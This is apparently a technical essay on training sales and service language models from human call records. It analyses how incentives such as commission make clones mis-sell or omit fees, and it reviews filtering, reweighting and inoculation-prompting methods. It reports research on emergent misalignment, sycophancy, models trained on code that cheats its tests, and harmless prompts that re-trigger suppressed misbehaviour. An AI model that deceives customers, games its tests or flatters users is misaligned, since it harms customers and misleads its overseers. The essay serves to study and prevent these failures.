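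There is still good reason to expect the effect, because the buyers saw the pitches but not the product descriptions and so couldn't tell when a model had made something up. In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the description didn't mention silicone. Customers on the phone often can't check a claim either, and when they can't, a sale shows only that they found the claim attractive. Real people also preferred the pitches from Llama trained with text feedback, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons.

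Because the models wrote their own pitches, the experiment tests selection and not the cloning of human staff. The selection was also fairly weak, since choosing the better of two pitches keeps half of them and, by the earlier formula, can at most double the share of misrepresentation. A company that trains on its top fifth of sellers selects more strongly, and its staff may mislead customers far more often than these models did.

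### Subtracting points for bad sales

A company could combine sales with a measure of quality. In the example of the 100 staff, let each worker's score be sales minus $\lambda$ times unsuitable sales. A careful seller scores 10 and a top seller scores $20 - 10\lambda$. Setting $\lambda = 1$ is the same as counting only suitable sales, which produced the tie, so careful sellers rank higher only if the penalty for an unsuitable sale is larger than the credit for making it.

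The penalty must be larger still if the company misses some unsuitable sales. If it detects only a share $d$, the top sellers score $20 - 10d\lambda$, and the careful sellers rank higher only when $\lambda > 1/d$. With one in five detected, the penalty must exceed five sales, which may look excessive to a manager who doesn't know how many unsuitable sales go undetected.

A minimum standard avoids having to choose a penalty. The company could drop everyone with a suitability rate below 90% and rank the rest by sales. If every unsuitable sale is detected, this removes all twenty top sellers. If one in five is detected, each of them appears to have two unsuitable sales out of 20, a suitability rate of exactly 90%, so they pass and go to the top of the ranking. The filter then does no better than ranking by sales alone.

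### Automated call scores as labels

Checking quality by hand is expensive, so a developer may prefer labels from software that scores every call. *Co-op Legal Services defends use of AI to monitor client calls* (Rose, 2026) describes one such system. It records calls about wills, probate and estates, assesses more than 50 aspects of each, and gives managers a percentage score. A whistleblower called it "oppressive and dystopian". The firm rejects that description and says reviewing every conversation helps it keep standards high and support its staff. Rose doesn't report that the system scores sales, or that anyone uses its scores to train a model, but scores like these would be convenient labels for filtered cloning.

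This kind of monitoring is common. Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, surveyed more than 700 workers in British call centres. In telecoms and finance, 81.3% of agents were under constant voice recording, which typically includes software that analyses sentiment. Union representatives said the resulting measures can affect variable pay by up to 40%.

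A scorer that reads whole conversations could detect some of the problems that a sales total doesn't record, such as pressure on a reluctant customer. Even an imperfect scorer can help. Suppose 15% of calls contain mis-selling, and the scorer passes 20% of those calls and 90% of the others. Mis-selling then appears in about 4% of the remaining calls ($0.15 \times 0.2 / (0.15 \times 0.2 + 0.85 \times 0.9)$).

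If the company then ties pay to the score, and staff discover wording that gets mis-selling past the scorer 95% of the time, the same filter leaves mis-selling in about 16% of calls, slightly more than with no filter. An accuracy test from before the pay change would not reveal this. The company could more safely apply the scorer to recordings made before anyone had a reason to game it, or choose training data with a separate scorer that has no effect on pay. Keeping the criteria secret might slow the gaming, but Pannini and Benassi found that it also leaves workers unsure why they lost points and how to improve.

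Customer sentiment is a particularly doubtful label for advice. The Indian insurance agents often went along with customers' mistaken preferences, and customers probably sound happier when agents agree with them than when agents correct them. Suppose agents go along with 30% of customers' mistakes and correct the rest. If 90% of customers sound pleased after agreement and 50% after a correction, keeping only the calls where the customer sounds pleased raises the share of agreement from 30% to 44%.

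Many of the union representatives also suspected that the software is sensitive to accents and could disadvantage neurodiverse staff. If they are right, a filter would remove some good advisers because of how they speak, and a text model would be trained without their advice even though accents don't appear in text.

Some call centres let workers ask a manager to review a low score, and a developer could use the corrected scores as labels. But workers have no reason to challenge a score that is too high, so appeals would restore good calls the software had marked down while leaving in the data any calls with mis-selling that it had passed.

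## Estimating demonstrator quality from the demonstrations

A company that doesn't trust its sales totals or call scores can still compare its agents with one another. If nine agents explain a refund in much the same way and the tenth gives a different answer every time, the tenth is probably the weak one. Algorithms built on this idea need to know who produced each record, but not how well anyone performed.

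The idea comes from data labelling, where several people often label the same item and nobody knows the right answer. The Dawid–Skene method, from 1979, estimates each person's error rate by comparing their labels with everyone else's, and gives more weight to the labels of reliable people. In a simulation with two adversarial labellers among twelve, *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a score of 0.882 for this method and 0.812 for a majority vote. But the method assumes that people make their mistakes independently, which may not be true when they share a bonus.

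### Skill as the opposite of randomness

Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, brought the idea to behavioral cloning with a method called ILEED. It assumes that there is one ideal policy $\pi^*$, and that demonstrators depart from it only by acting at random. If demonstrator $i$ has skill $\rho_i(s)$ in situation $s$, between 0 and 1, and there are $|A|$ possible actions, then

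$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a \mid s) + \frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|A|}.$$

Skill can vary with the situation, so an agent may be good at billing and poor at technical faults. A network describes each situation with a short list of numbers, each representing how much one hidden ability matters there. Each demonstrator has a matching list of strengths in those abilities. The method multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the results and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1.

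Training estimates the ideal policy and the demonstrators' skills together, adjusting both to make the recorded actions as probable as possible under the formula. A better estimate of the policy makes it clearer which demonstrators depart from it, and better skill estimates show whose actions to learn from. If every skill is set to 1, the method reduces to plain cloning.

Beliaev and colleagues report that ILEED outperformed competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, but that count seems to include ties, since their tables show 13 wins, 8 ties for first place and 2 losses. The most striking win came in a small grid world with obstacles, where one demonstrator nearly always followed a good policy and the other nine moved almost at random. One good demonstrator was enough for ILEED because the other nine had no habit in common. ILEED earned an average reward of 0.91, compared with 0.18 for plain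 cloning.

The gains were smaller with human data. Six people operated a robot arm to place a square nut on a rod. Across seven combinations of their recordings, ILEED succeeded 66.4% of the time on average, compared with 61.6% for the strongest cloning method. With all six people's recordings, both succeeded 78% of the time. In a chess test, ILEED correctly ranked five groups of players without seeing their ratings, though its skill estimates ranged only from 0.921 to 0.933. Chess suits ILEED fairly well because blunders are scattered, as in the earlier chess experiment.

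### Seven agents who leave out the same fee

Suppose ten agents answer the same question about the full cost of a phone plan. Three give a complete answer, and the other seven each leave out a different fact, which makes eight possible replies. If ILEED estimates skill separately for this question, its best fit treats the complete answer as the ideal policy and assigns a skill of 1 to the three agents who gave it and 0 to the other seven. The trained model then gives the complete answer every time, although only 30% of the records contain it.

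Suppose that all seven leave out the same set-up fee because mentioning it costs them sales, and that the model distinguishes only between replies with and without the fee. If the ideal policy is to mention the fee, the formula can give each of the seven omissions a probability of at most one half, so the highest possible likelihood for one call from each agent is $(1/2)^7 = 1/128$. If the ideal policy is to leave the fee out, only the three honest replies have to be treated as random, and the highest possible likelihood is $(1/2)^3 = 1/8$. Leaving out the fee therefore fits the records 16 times better, and with ten calls from each agent it fits over a trillion times better.

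ILEED would therefore give the seven agents who leave out the fee a skill of 1 and the three honest ones a skill of 0. A plain clone would leave out the fee in 70% of calls, but a model trained with ILEED would leave it out in all of them.

(The result depends on how many replies the model tells apart. If it still distinguished eight, random behaviour would be a worse explanation of the three honest answers. The best fit would then be plain cloning, with the fee missing in 70% of replies and everyone rated fully skilled. A language model can write so many different replies that it might well end up there, but this wouldn't restore the fee either.)

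More data from the same ten agents would only make the wrong answer look more certain. The Dawid–Skene method has the same problem. *Snorkel* (2017) sets out a standard guarantee for the method that requires people to be right more than half the time on average, but these agents are right 30% of the time.

Some methods don't need to know who produced each record. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) includes one as a baseline. This method trains a clone on all the demonstrations, then weights each one by the inverse of the clone's loss on it. A habit that most staff share is easy to predict, so it gets more weight. In the fee example the loss is $-\log 0.7 = 0.36$ for an omission and $-\log 0.3 = 1.20$ for an honest reply, so each omission would get more than three times the weight of an honest reply, and omissions' share of the total weight would rise from 70% to 89%.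 The method then subtracts the smallest weight from every weight, which would reduce the weight of the honest replies to zero.

Shared error is also a practical problem when language models are the judges. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) reports that when pairs of models judged the same true and false claims, up to 37% of the claims both models accepted were false. Pairing models from different families made their errors less correlated but barely changed how often both accepted a false claim. A company that asks two models whether a transcript looks fine therefore cannot treat their agreement as confirmation.

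Armstrong and Mindermann note that systematic mistakes also distort the results of inverse reinforcement learning when it assumes errors are random. A method can try to learn the bias instead, but the method in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) still needs assumptions, such as that people behave close to optimally.

### Two shared policies instead of random errors

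Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, drop the assumption that mistakes are random. They object that a person may consistently struggle with one skill without acting randomly in general. Their method, LEOS-IL, assumes that all demonstrators draw on the same two policies, one good and one bad, and differ only in how often they use the good one. If demonstrator $i$ uses it for a share $\alpha_i$ of the records, the distribution of that person's situations and actions is

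$$D_i(s,a) = \alpha_i\, D_{\text{good}}(s,a) + (1-\alpha_i)\, D_{\text{bad}}(s,a).$$

The bad policy can be any consistent habit, such as leaving out a fee, so this model fits a sales desk with a shared bonus much better.

Since the records don't come with labels for good and bad, the method trains a network on a question it can check, which is who produced each record. Let $f$ be the probability that a record came from the good policy, on a scale where good and bad start out equally likely. If everyone supplied the same number of records, the chance that a record came from demonstrator $i$ is

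$$P(i \mid s,a) = \frac{\alpha_i f + (1-\alpha_i)(1-f)}{\sum_j \big[\alpha_j f + (1-\alpha_j)(1-f)\big]}.$$

If two people use the good policy 90% and 10% of the time, a record that certainly came from the good policy has a 90% chance of being the first person's. The method reverses this reasoning and learns the values of $f$ that best predict who produced each record.

The shares $\alpha_i$ are also unknown, so the method starts with random guesses. It then alternates between fitting $f$ using the current shares and resetting each person's share to the fraction of their records with $f$ above one half. Sometimes the estimates become the same for everyone, and the method starts again with new guesses.

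This procedure sorts the records into two groups but doesn't show which group is good. Pan and colleagues therefore have an expert check the labels on five records, and swap the two groups' labels if most of those five are wrong. In their tests, checking one record worked about as well as checking five.

The second stage needs a simulator, in which a new model is trained by reinforcement learning. The reward, $-\log(1-f)$, is higher for actions that look more like the good policy. During this training, the method keeps refining $f$ by treating the best-scoring share $k$ of the demonstrations as good and the new model's own attempts as bad, and it updates the demonstrations' labels as the scores change. The relabelling stops when the set of good demonstrations stops changing, because labelling the model's attempts as bad would corrupt the scores once the model is competent.

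The tests used simulated bodies that learn to move, such as a four-legged "ant". Six demonstrators supplied 5,000 samples each, some from a fully trained policy and the rest from an early, clumsy version of it. In the easier test, the share of good samples ranged from 10% to 90% across demonstrators. LEOS-IL earned at least twice the reward of every competing method given the same mixed data, and its first stage sorted over 99.9% of samples correctly in the four main tasks.

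In the harder test, only 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's samples were good. The last column below shows a benchmark that was given only the good samples. It uses GAIL, a method that also trains in the simulator and learns to resemble the demonstrations.

| Simulated body | Plain cloning | ILEED | LEOS-IL | GAIL, good samples only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,473 | 1,377 | 5,932 | 5,542 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,754 | 3,768 | 7,335 | 9,194 |
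| Swimmer | 28 | 34 | 195 | 244 |
| Walker2d | 437 | 605 | 2,962 | 3,533 |

Plain cloning and ILEED learned only from the records, while LEOS-IL also practised in the simulator, so the comparison isn't quite like with like. Practice can't explain the whole gap, though, because GAIL practised too and earned only 1,440 on Ant when it learned from all the samples. Some of ILEED's low scores also reflect a decline late in training. On Swimmer in the easier test, its best saved version scored 345, above LEOS-IL's 305, but its last few versions averaged 17. (Picking the best version would have required knowing the true reward.)

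A more serious problem for a company is that Pan and colleagues set $k$ to the true share of good samples, which nobody knows for real staff. Setting $k$ too low did little harm, but in the harder Ant test, where 10% of samples were good, setting it to 20% cut the reward from 5,932 to 1,757.

In the fee example, the method could identify the good replies even though they make up only 30% of the total, which ILEED can't do. It would detect that the replies mentioning the fee come from three particular agents and group them together, and an expert would then label that group as good. The result therefore depends on the expert. A sales manager who thinks it normal not to mention the fee would reverse it.

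The staff also have to differ in quality. If all ten agents leave out the fee in 70% of calls, every $\alpha_i$ is the same and the formula gives each agent a one-in-ten chance whatever the value of $f$. The records then contain no information about which replies are good. Pan and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem in the harder test, where the demonstrators were similar. After the first stage, only 43% to 79% of the samples labelled good were actually good, though the second stage raised this to between 88% and almost 100%.

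Real staff also differ in many ways unrelated to honesty. If half the staff write formally and half casually, the method may sort the replies by tone, and a single expert check would then result in one tone being labeled good. Checking a few dozen replies would be safer, because a mismatch between the expert's verdicts and the two groups would reveal the error.

### Weights from a few trusted examples

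If a company has a small set of demonstrations it trusts, such as calls that an independent reviewer has approved, it can weight the other demonstrations by how closely they resemble that set.

Pandian and Baheri (2025), in *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning*, do this with a discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell trusted records from the rest. If it gives a record a probability $d$ of belonging to the trusted set, the record gets the weight

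$$w = \frac{d}{1-d},$$

but never less than 0.001 or more than 2. When the classifier sees equal numbers from both sets, the best possible $d/(1-d)$ is the frequency of such a record among trusted demonstrations divided by its frequency in the whole dataset. Weighting by this ratio makes the full dataset behave like a much larger trusted one.

If all the trusted calls mention the fee and 30% of the ordinary ones do, an ideal discriminator gives calls that mention it a ratio of $1/0.3 = 3.3$, which the cap reduces to 2. Calls that leave the fee out get a weight of 0.001, so they make up about 0.1% of the weighted data instead of 70%. This holds even though most staff leave out the fee, because the method compares their calls with the trusted ones, not with each other.

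In simulated control tasks, the method kept over 80% of its normal performance with up to 60% of the data corrupted, while plain cloning kept about half. But the corruption was mostly random noise or scrambling, which is easier to spot than a missing sentence, and the trusted set was fairly large, at 20% of the expert demonstrations. The method also did well in one task even when every training record had corrupted actions, which is hard to explain because reweighting can't supply good records that the data lacks.

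The weights can be unreliable when there are few trusted examples. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) warns that a discriminator tends to draw a biased boundary when ordinary records vastly outnumber trusted ones, and that the estimated ratios vary a lot. *Robust Offline Imitation Learning Through State-level Trajectory Stitching* (2025) notes that a discriminator measures only similarity to the expert data. If the trusted calls all come from the complaints team, the discriminator may reward apologies and ignore the fee.

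Influence functions ask instead whether training on a record would make the model better at predicting the trusted ones. For each recorded action, Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, compute the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, which is the direction in which training on that action would push the model's parameters. They scale it to length one and call it $g(s,a)$. The score of an action is its closest match in the trusted set $V$:

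$$\text{score}(s,a) = \max_{(s',a') \in V} g(s',a')^{\top} g(s,a).$$

They average the scores over each demonstration, keep the highest-scoring demonstrations and train on those alone. The weights are therefore all or nothing.

In a simulated task of putting a drinks can in the right bin, the dataset contained 100 successful attempts and 100 failures, plus 10 trusted successes. Successful attempts made up 99.4% of the data the method kept. A model trained on the kept data succeeded 99.2% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the best competing selection method. When a real robot arm grasped a banana, the success rates were 86.7% and 56.7%, respectively.

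The method had some help in these tests. Lee and colleagues told it how many successful attempts there were to keep. In the can task they also cut the reaching movement out of the trusted examples, since successes and failures shared it, so the method compared only the parts where quality showed. (They left it in for the competing methods, which they say would otherwise have done badly.)

Averaging over a whole call could easily hide a missing fee. Suppose a call has 20 replies. The one that should have mentioned the fee scores 0.1, and the other 19 score 0.8. The call averages 0.765, compared with 0.8 for an honest call. Small differences in greeting or phrasing could change the average by more than that. A company could follow the example of the can task and score only the part of the call where the customer asks about price.

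The trusted calls also have to cover the relevant situation. If customers ask about the full cost in one call in twenty, ten randomly chosen trusted calls have a 60% chance of containing no such question. Ten well-chosen calls about price would be more useful here than a much larger random sample.

Some influence methods use outcomes instead of trusted demonstrations. *CUPID* (2025) runs the trained robot, records how well it does and traces the result back to the demonstrations that helped or hurt. It found that choosing demonstrations by intuitive measures of quality sometimes gave worse results than choosing them at random. *ATHENA* (2026) also scores each test run as a success or a failure. On a sales desk, counting each sale as a success would bring back the problems of filtering by sales.

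All these imitation methods were tested on robots, games and simulated control, not on sales or customer service. The poor demonstrators in these tests were mostly clumsy or random, and their failures were easy to see, such as a robot dropping a can. But a sales agent who doesn't mention a fee in order to earn a bonus may be the most fluent person on the team. Success at filtering out clumsiness is therefore weak evidence that the same methods would filter out mis-selling.

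### Agreement between staff on different pay

A company learns more from agreement when the people who agree have different reasons to be wrong. Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on the social network X, relies on this. Volunteers rate short notes that add context to posts, and a note appears only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful.

*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) explains that ordinary reliability estimates fail for Community Notes because a partisan rater can agree with the consensus for political reasons and look reliable. The existing algorithm therefore estimates the effect of raters' politics separately from the note's quality. Goyal and colleagues add an estimate of how closely each rater tracks quality after accounting for politics. On notes with many ratings, their version needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings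 to match the existing algorithm's accuracy. Because nobody knows a note's true quality, accuracy here means agreement with the algorithms' results when they use all the ratings.

On a sales desk, agents could be grouped by pay scheme instead of politics. Suppose three salaried agents, who all mention the fee, join the ten on a bonus. Agents who leave it out still outnumber those who mention it, seven to six. But the omission rate is 70% among staff on a bonus and zero among salaried staff, so if the company averages the two rates, it gets 35%. By this measure, mentioning the fee is the majority behaviour, and a consensus-based method would select it.

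This works only if the pay schemes distort the answer in different ways. If managers judge the salaried agents on handle time, they may leave out the fee as well, because explaining it takes a minute. The two groups would then agree for different bad reasons, and the company would take their agreement as strong evidence of good practice.

Paying staff according to the skill estimates would be risky whichever method a company uses. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) analyses schemes that reward people for agreeing with their peers. If everyone else makes no effort, each person does best by making none either. The paper proves that, for a broad class of these schemes, checking some reports against the truth can motivate honest effort with fewer checks if there are no rewards for agreement. On the invented desk, a bonus for agreeing with colleagues would give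 the three honest agents a reason to stop mentioning the fee.

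## Using audits, later outcomes and pay records to correct the data

Comparing agents can't reveal a fault they all share. To find one, a company needs information from outside the conversations, such as an independent reviewer's verdict, what later happened to the customer, or the agent's pay scheme.

### Reviewing the sales

Suppose a company has records of 1,000 sales, 200 of them unsuitable. Its reviewers catch 80% of the unsuitable sales and wrongly reject 5% of the suitable ones, so they remove 160 unsuitable sales and 40 suitable ones. Of the 800 that remain, 40 are unsuitable, so the unsuitable share has fallen from 20% to 5%.

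A second review with the same error rates would leave 8 unsuitable sales in 730, or about 1%, but only if the two teams made unrelated mistakes. Both teams will probably miss sales that look fine on paper. The 5% is also an average, and a clone learns each situation separately. If all 40 missed sales involve agents who never mentioned a cheaper policy, the review has barely changed what the clone will do when a cheaper policy would suit the customer better.

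Reviewers make fewer mistakes if they can see the customer's file and speak to the customer. At Lloyds, contacting customers led the banks to expect that most of the sales that had looked suspect were acceptable. But at 15 minutes per sale, reviewing 1,000 sales takes 250 hours, so a company with a large archive would have to review a sample and use it as the trusted set for the weighting methods described earlier.

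Reviewers also need to be independent of the sales targets. The FCA found that the managers responsible for good practice among Lloyds advisers were themselves appraised partly on sales targets. If a similar conflict cut the detection rate in the example from 80% to 40%, 120 of the remaining 880 sales would be unsuitable, or 14%. A company can measure the detection rate by mixing in sales it already knows to be unsuitable and counting how many the reviewers catch.

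### Waiting to see what happened

Companies usually record money received, cancellations, complaints and repeat contacts, which all give some information about whether a conversation served the customer. In the American fundraising experiment, commission raised pledges but apparently not donations, and Gallen and colleagues report that only 42% of the people who pledged went on to give. If the charity had selected training calls by money received, it would have dropped more than half of the calls it would have kept by selecting on pledges.

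Such labels are noisy, because people forget pledges and cancel good products. Suppose that 60% of customers with an unsuitable product eventually cancel, compared with 10% of the others. After the company drops the cancelled sales from the original 1,000, 80 of the remaining 800 are unsuitable, or 10%. If it trains its model when only half of the cancellations have come in, 140 of the remaining 900 are unsuitable, or 16%. Waiting longer gives better labels but older conversations, which may describe products and prices that no longer exist.

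Using both the review and the cancellations would leave 16 unsuitable sales in 700, or 2%, if their errors were independent. But a customer who never heard of the cheaper policy has no reason to cancel, and a reviewer may not notice that it was never mentioned. If none of the 40 unsuitable sales that reviewers missed led to a cancellation, all 40 would remain in a total of 724, or 5.5%. That is slightly worse than using the review alone, because the cancellations would have removed only suitable sales.

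Missing outcomes cause similar problems. A caller who gives up in frustration doesn't ring back, so a filter based on repeat contacts counts the call as a success. When an agent advises against buying, there is no sale to track, so a filter that keeps only sales that went well discards the call. The company can keep these calls by removing only the sales that went wrong.

It can also be hard to tell which conversation caused an outcome. Gallen and colleagues note that several campaigns may contact the same donor over the years, which makes it complex and costly to link donations to individual callers. Comparisons between agents are fairer when the agents receive similar calls. The charity's callers did, because the researchers assigned the lists at random. If a desk sends its hardest cases to its best agents, those agents may have the most repeat contacts.

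An outcome, like an automated call score, may become less reliable once pay depends on it. If agents lose commission when a customer cancels within three months, some will find ways to delay the cancellation until the fourth. The charity tied part of some callers' pay to donations six months later, but this came to less than $200 per caller, so they had little to gain from gaming it. If the sums were larger, labels from before the rule changed would again be safer to use.

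### Giving more weight to staff on other pay

If the company knows how it paid each agent, it can count records from less distorted pay schemes more heavily. Let $c_i$ be the incentive regime behind record $i$, $p(c_i)$ that regime's share of the records and $q(c_i)$ the share the company would like it to have. In the weighted likelihood given earlier, record $i$ then has the weight

$$w_i = \frac{q(c_i)}{p(c_i)}.$$

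With 900 calls by agents on commission and 100 by agents on flat pay, giving each group half the total weight means weighting each commission call at 0.56 and each flat-pay call at 5. The price is that the result depends heavily on a few calls. The effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted calls that would give an average the same precision, is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{900 \times 0.56^2 + 100 \times 5^2} \approx 360.$$

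Suppose agents make unsuitable sales in 12% of calls on commission and 4% on flat pay. The company can then choose between these results:

| Weight on flat-pay calls | Effective number of calls | Unsuitable sales by an ideal clone |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (no reweighting) | 1,000 | 11.2% |
| 50% | 360 | 8.0% |
| 90% | 123 | 4.8% |
| 100% | 100 | 4.0% |

These numbers could overstate or understate the real loss. A language model can already write polite sentences, so it needs few examples of them. But if only two people made the 100 flat-pay calls, the clone may pick up their personal quirks, and more calls from the same two people might not prevent this. The flat-pay calls, like the trusted examples, also have to cover the situations that matter.

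People on different pay schemes also differ in other ways. In the fundraising experiment, women were more likely to accept flat pay and men to accept commission. More skilled callers tended to stay longer on commission but leave sooner on flat pay. When the organisers told several commissioned callers that their pay would change to a flat rate, all of them quit. Giving more weight to data from flat-pay staff in such a workplace would make the clone put less pressure on donors, but the clone would also learn from less persuasive people.

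Records of the same person under both schemes would help separate the effect of pay from the effect of who accepts it. Gallen and colleagues had such records for some callers, who worked the first week on flat pay, as everyone did that week, and then moved to commission. But these callers were beginners when they were on flat pay, so experience could also explain a change in their conduct. Half of the flat-pay callers in Chicago made false entries, so flat pay doesn't guarantee good conduct either.

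### Labelling each record with its pay scheme

A company can keep all its training transcripts by adding a line to each, such as "Pay: commission" or "Pay: flat". It then starts every customer conversation with the flat-pay line. If the model learns how conduct differs between the two pay types, it can learn product facts from all 1,000 calls but sales habits mainly from the 100 flat-pay calls. In the example above, an ideal clone would make unsuitable sales in 4% of calls.

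The idea comes from conditional training, in which a model learns to respond differently depending on a token or instruction. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) list several such methods, going back to 2017, and note that they need labels separating desired from undesired outputs. Pay records are a crude substitute for these labels. They don't show whether a particular call was good, but they cost little and an agent can't easily alter them.

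A label can work well when the difference between examples is obvious. In another paper with the main title *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers, half in Spanish and half in French. Without labels, the model answered other questions in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to only the Spanish half and left it out after training, the model reliably answered in French. Labelling only the commission calls might therefore be enough, although agents on different pay say much the same things in most calls, and "commission" names a possible cause of the bad conduct without describing it.

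Training on contrasting answers to the same question may help. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) trains a model on hazardous biology questions, each paired with a dangerous answer that follows a special token and a refusal that appears without it. The model refuses in use because developers leave the token out. A company could look for common customer questions that staff on both pay schemes had answered, so that the label would be the main difference between the examples.

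A label can also have effects beyond its literal meaning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) ties unsafe training data to an invented word. Prompts that negated the instruction containing that word, or replaced the word with English synonyms, often still brought back the misaligned behaviour, though how strongly varied widely between training runs. The line "This agent is not on commission" could therefore make a clone behave more like a commissioned agent.

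### Inoculation prompting

Tan and colleagues and Wichers and colleagues both tested a technique they call inoculation prompting. The developer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then removes it when the model is in use. For example, the developer might add "Pressure the customer to buy, even if the product doesn't suit them" to the start of a sales transcript and leave the agent's replies unchanged.

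Asking for the unwanted behaviour during training may reduce it later because the model then needs less adjustment to produce it. Suppose a model gives a certain pushy reply 5% of the time after an ordinary prompt and 90% of the time after the instruction to pressure the customer. A training step raises the score of a reply with probability $p$ in proportion to $1-p$. The instruction reduces that factor from 0.95 to 0.10, so training changes the model's behaviour without the instruction much less. Consistent with this, Wichers and colleagues found that the instructions eliciting more of the bad behaviour before training tend to work better as inoculations, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of their five cases.

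The technique can separate habits that occur in the same reply, which filtering can't do. Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. After inoculation against Spanish, it almost never used Spanish but still often wrote in capitals. Wichers and colleagues trained a small model only on code that cheated its tests. With two of the four inoculating instructions they tried, it wrote correct code more often than before training, presumably because the cheating examples still taught it Python syntax and how to follow instructions.

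Most staff records are honest, so the effect of inoculating clean data also matters. In experiments by Wichers and colleagues, it did no significant harm to task performance, though in one setting it made the model worse at following instructions in general. A company might therefore add the instruction to every call without first finding the bad ones.

The instruction has to name the specific fault it is meant to prevent. Tan and colleagues used "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to prevent emergent misalignment from three narrow datasets. This nearly eliminated the broad misalignment, but the models kept the narrow habits they were trained on, such as writing insecure code. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, broad misalignment also fell, from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three 6.9-billion-parameter models. A sales clone trained with such a general instruction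 might pass tests for broad misalignment and still mis-sell insurance.

Small changes in wording can affect how well an inoculation works. In a test where a model learned to agree with users about maths, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

*Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* used a stricter version of that test that required the model to correct the user's mistake as well as stop agreeing with it. Instructions placed after the user's message cut agreement by 20.9 percentage points on average. But the models genuinely corrected the mistake in fewer than 0.6% of replies in every condition. Instead, they refused, gave no usable answer or kept the user's error while appearing to disagree. Similarly, an inoculated clone of the Indian insurance agents might stop endorsing whole-life policies without suggesting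 term insurance.

Part of the apparent benefit of inoculation may come from changing the prompt between training and testing. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) repeated seven earlier experiments and added irrelevant sentences to the training prompts, such as a fact about honey. In some cases, these sentences had much of the effect of a real inoculation. A fixed inoculating instruction also often suppressed behaviour that the researchers wanted to keep. Using thousands of paraphrases of the instruction usually restored some of the good behaviour, but often some of the bad as well. A company could check for the effect of the prompt change by training one clone with an irrelevant sentence in place of the inoculation.

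### When the bad behaviour comes back

After inoculation, other prompts, including harmless ones, can trigger the bad behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. Telling the trained model "You are a direct, honest assistant" then produced misaligned answers, which it had not done with the original model. Training on replies that the model itself had written under the instruction reduced the problem in GPT-4.1 but not in every model, and this isn't an option when the training data are records of human staff.

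For a sales bot, the most worrying trigger is an ordinary description of its job. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, inoculated models against dangerous advice about extreme sports. Misalignment came back when the prompt said the model worked for an adventure-sports retailer and helped customers choose equipment, which is the kind of prompt companies usually give their chatbots.

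Riché and colleagues propose replacing the instruction with a removable set of extra weights. They train these weights to produce the bad behaviour, freeze them while a second set learns the task, and then discard the first set. In three experiments, they found no triggers of this kind added by the basic version. Across nine experiments, it strongly suppressed the unwanted behaviour but kept less of the wanted behaviour than inoculation prompting did. The averages were too uncertain to show how much better it is overall.

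Adding a few carefully checked examples may also help. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that uses training data in which 5% of the examples are clean. The method repeats the clean examples until they make up a quarter of the training run, pairs them with varied ordinary prompts, and inoculates the other examples. Compared with inoculating everything, this reduced unwanted behaviour under ordinary prompts in all six experiments, which included sycophancy and harmful financial advice. It also kept more of the wanted behaviour on average. Repeating the small clean set worked about as well as using five to ten times as many distinct clean examples without repetition.

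Dymkiewicz and colleagues found that putting bad examples in the clean set did much more harm than inoculating good ones by mistake. Reviewers choosing the clean set should therefore reject anything doubtful, even if they lose many good calls. In the earlier example, 5% of the 800 sales that passed review were unsuitable, so the company would do better to pick a clean set of 50 that it was almost sure of. The researchers introduced errors at random, though, whereas real reviewers would probably keep missing the same subtle omissions.

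### Rewriting replies and training to a standard

If every agent leaves out the set-up fee, filtering, weighting or labeling the records won't produce an example of an agent mentioning it. A reviewer can create one by keeping the customer's question and replacing the agent's reply with one that includes the fee. The company then has to cut or rewrite the rest of the call, because the customer was responding to the original reply.

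Writing replies by hand is slow, so a developer may generate them with language models and keep the good ones. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) does this for complaint handling. Seven models took part in simulated complaints, and the researchers kept dialogues that scored at least 3 on each dimension of a justice scale. After screening the replies by hand, they had 5,125 examples for fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. They then generated five candidate replies from the fine-tuned model at each selected point in a dialogue and used them for direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour better replies over worse ones. The examples came from models, so no employee's bonus could distort them directly.

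Reinforcement learning can also correct a clone after training. Abdulhai and colleagues measured how far a listener's beliefs are from the truth and used that measure as a reward, which cut deception by 77.6% compared with other instruction-tuned models. The measure needs a list of the relevant facts, such as whether a house has a garage. A company could similarly list the set-up fee, the cancellation terms and the main exclusions. But a customer with only true beliefs about a product can still buy one that doesn't suit them, so suitability needs a separate measure.

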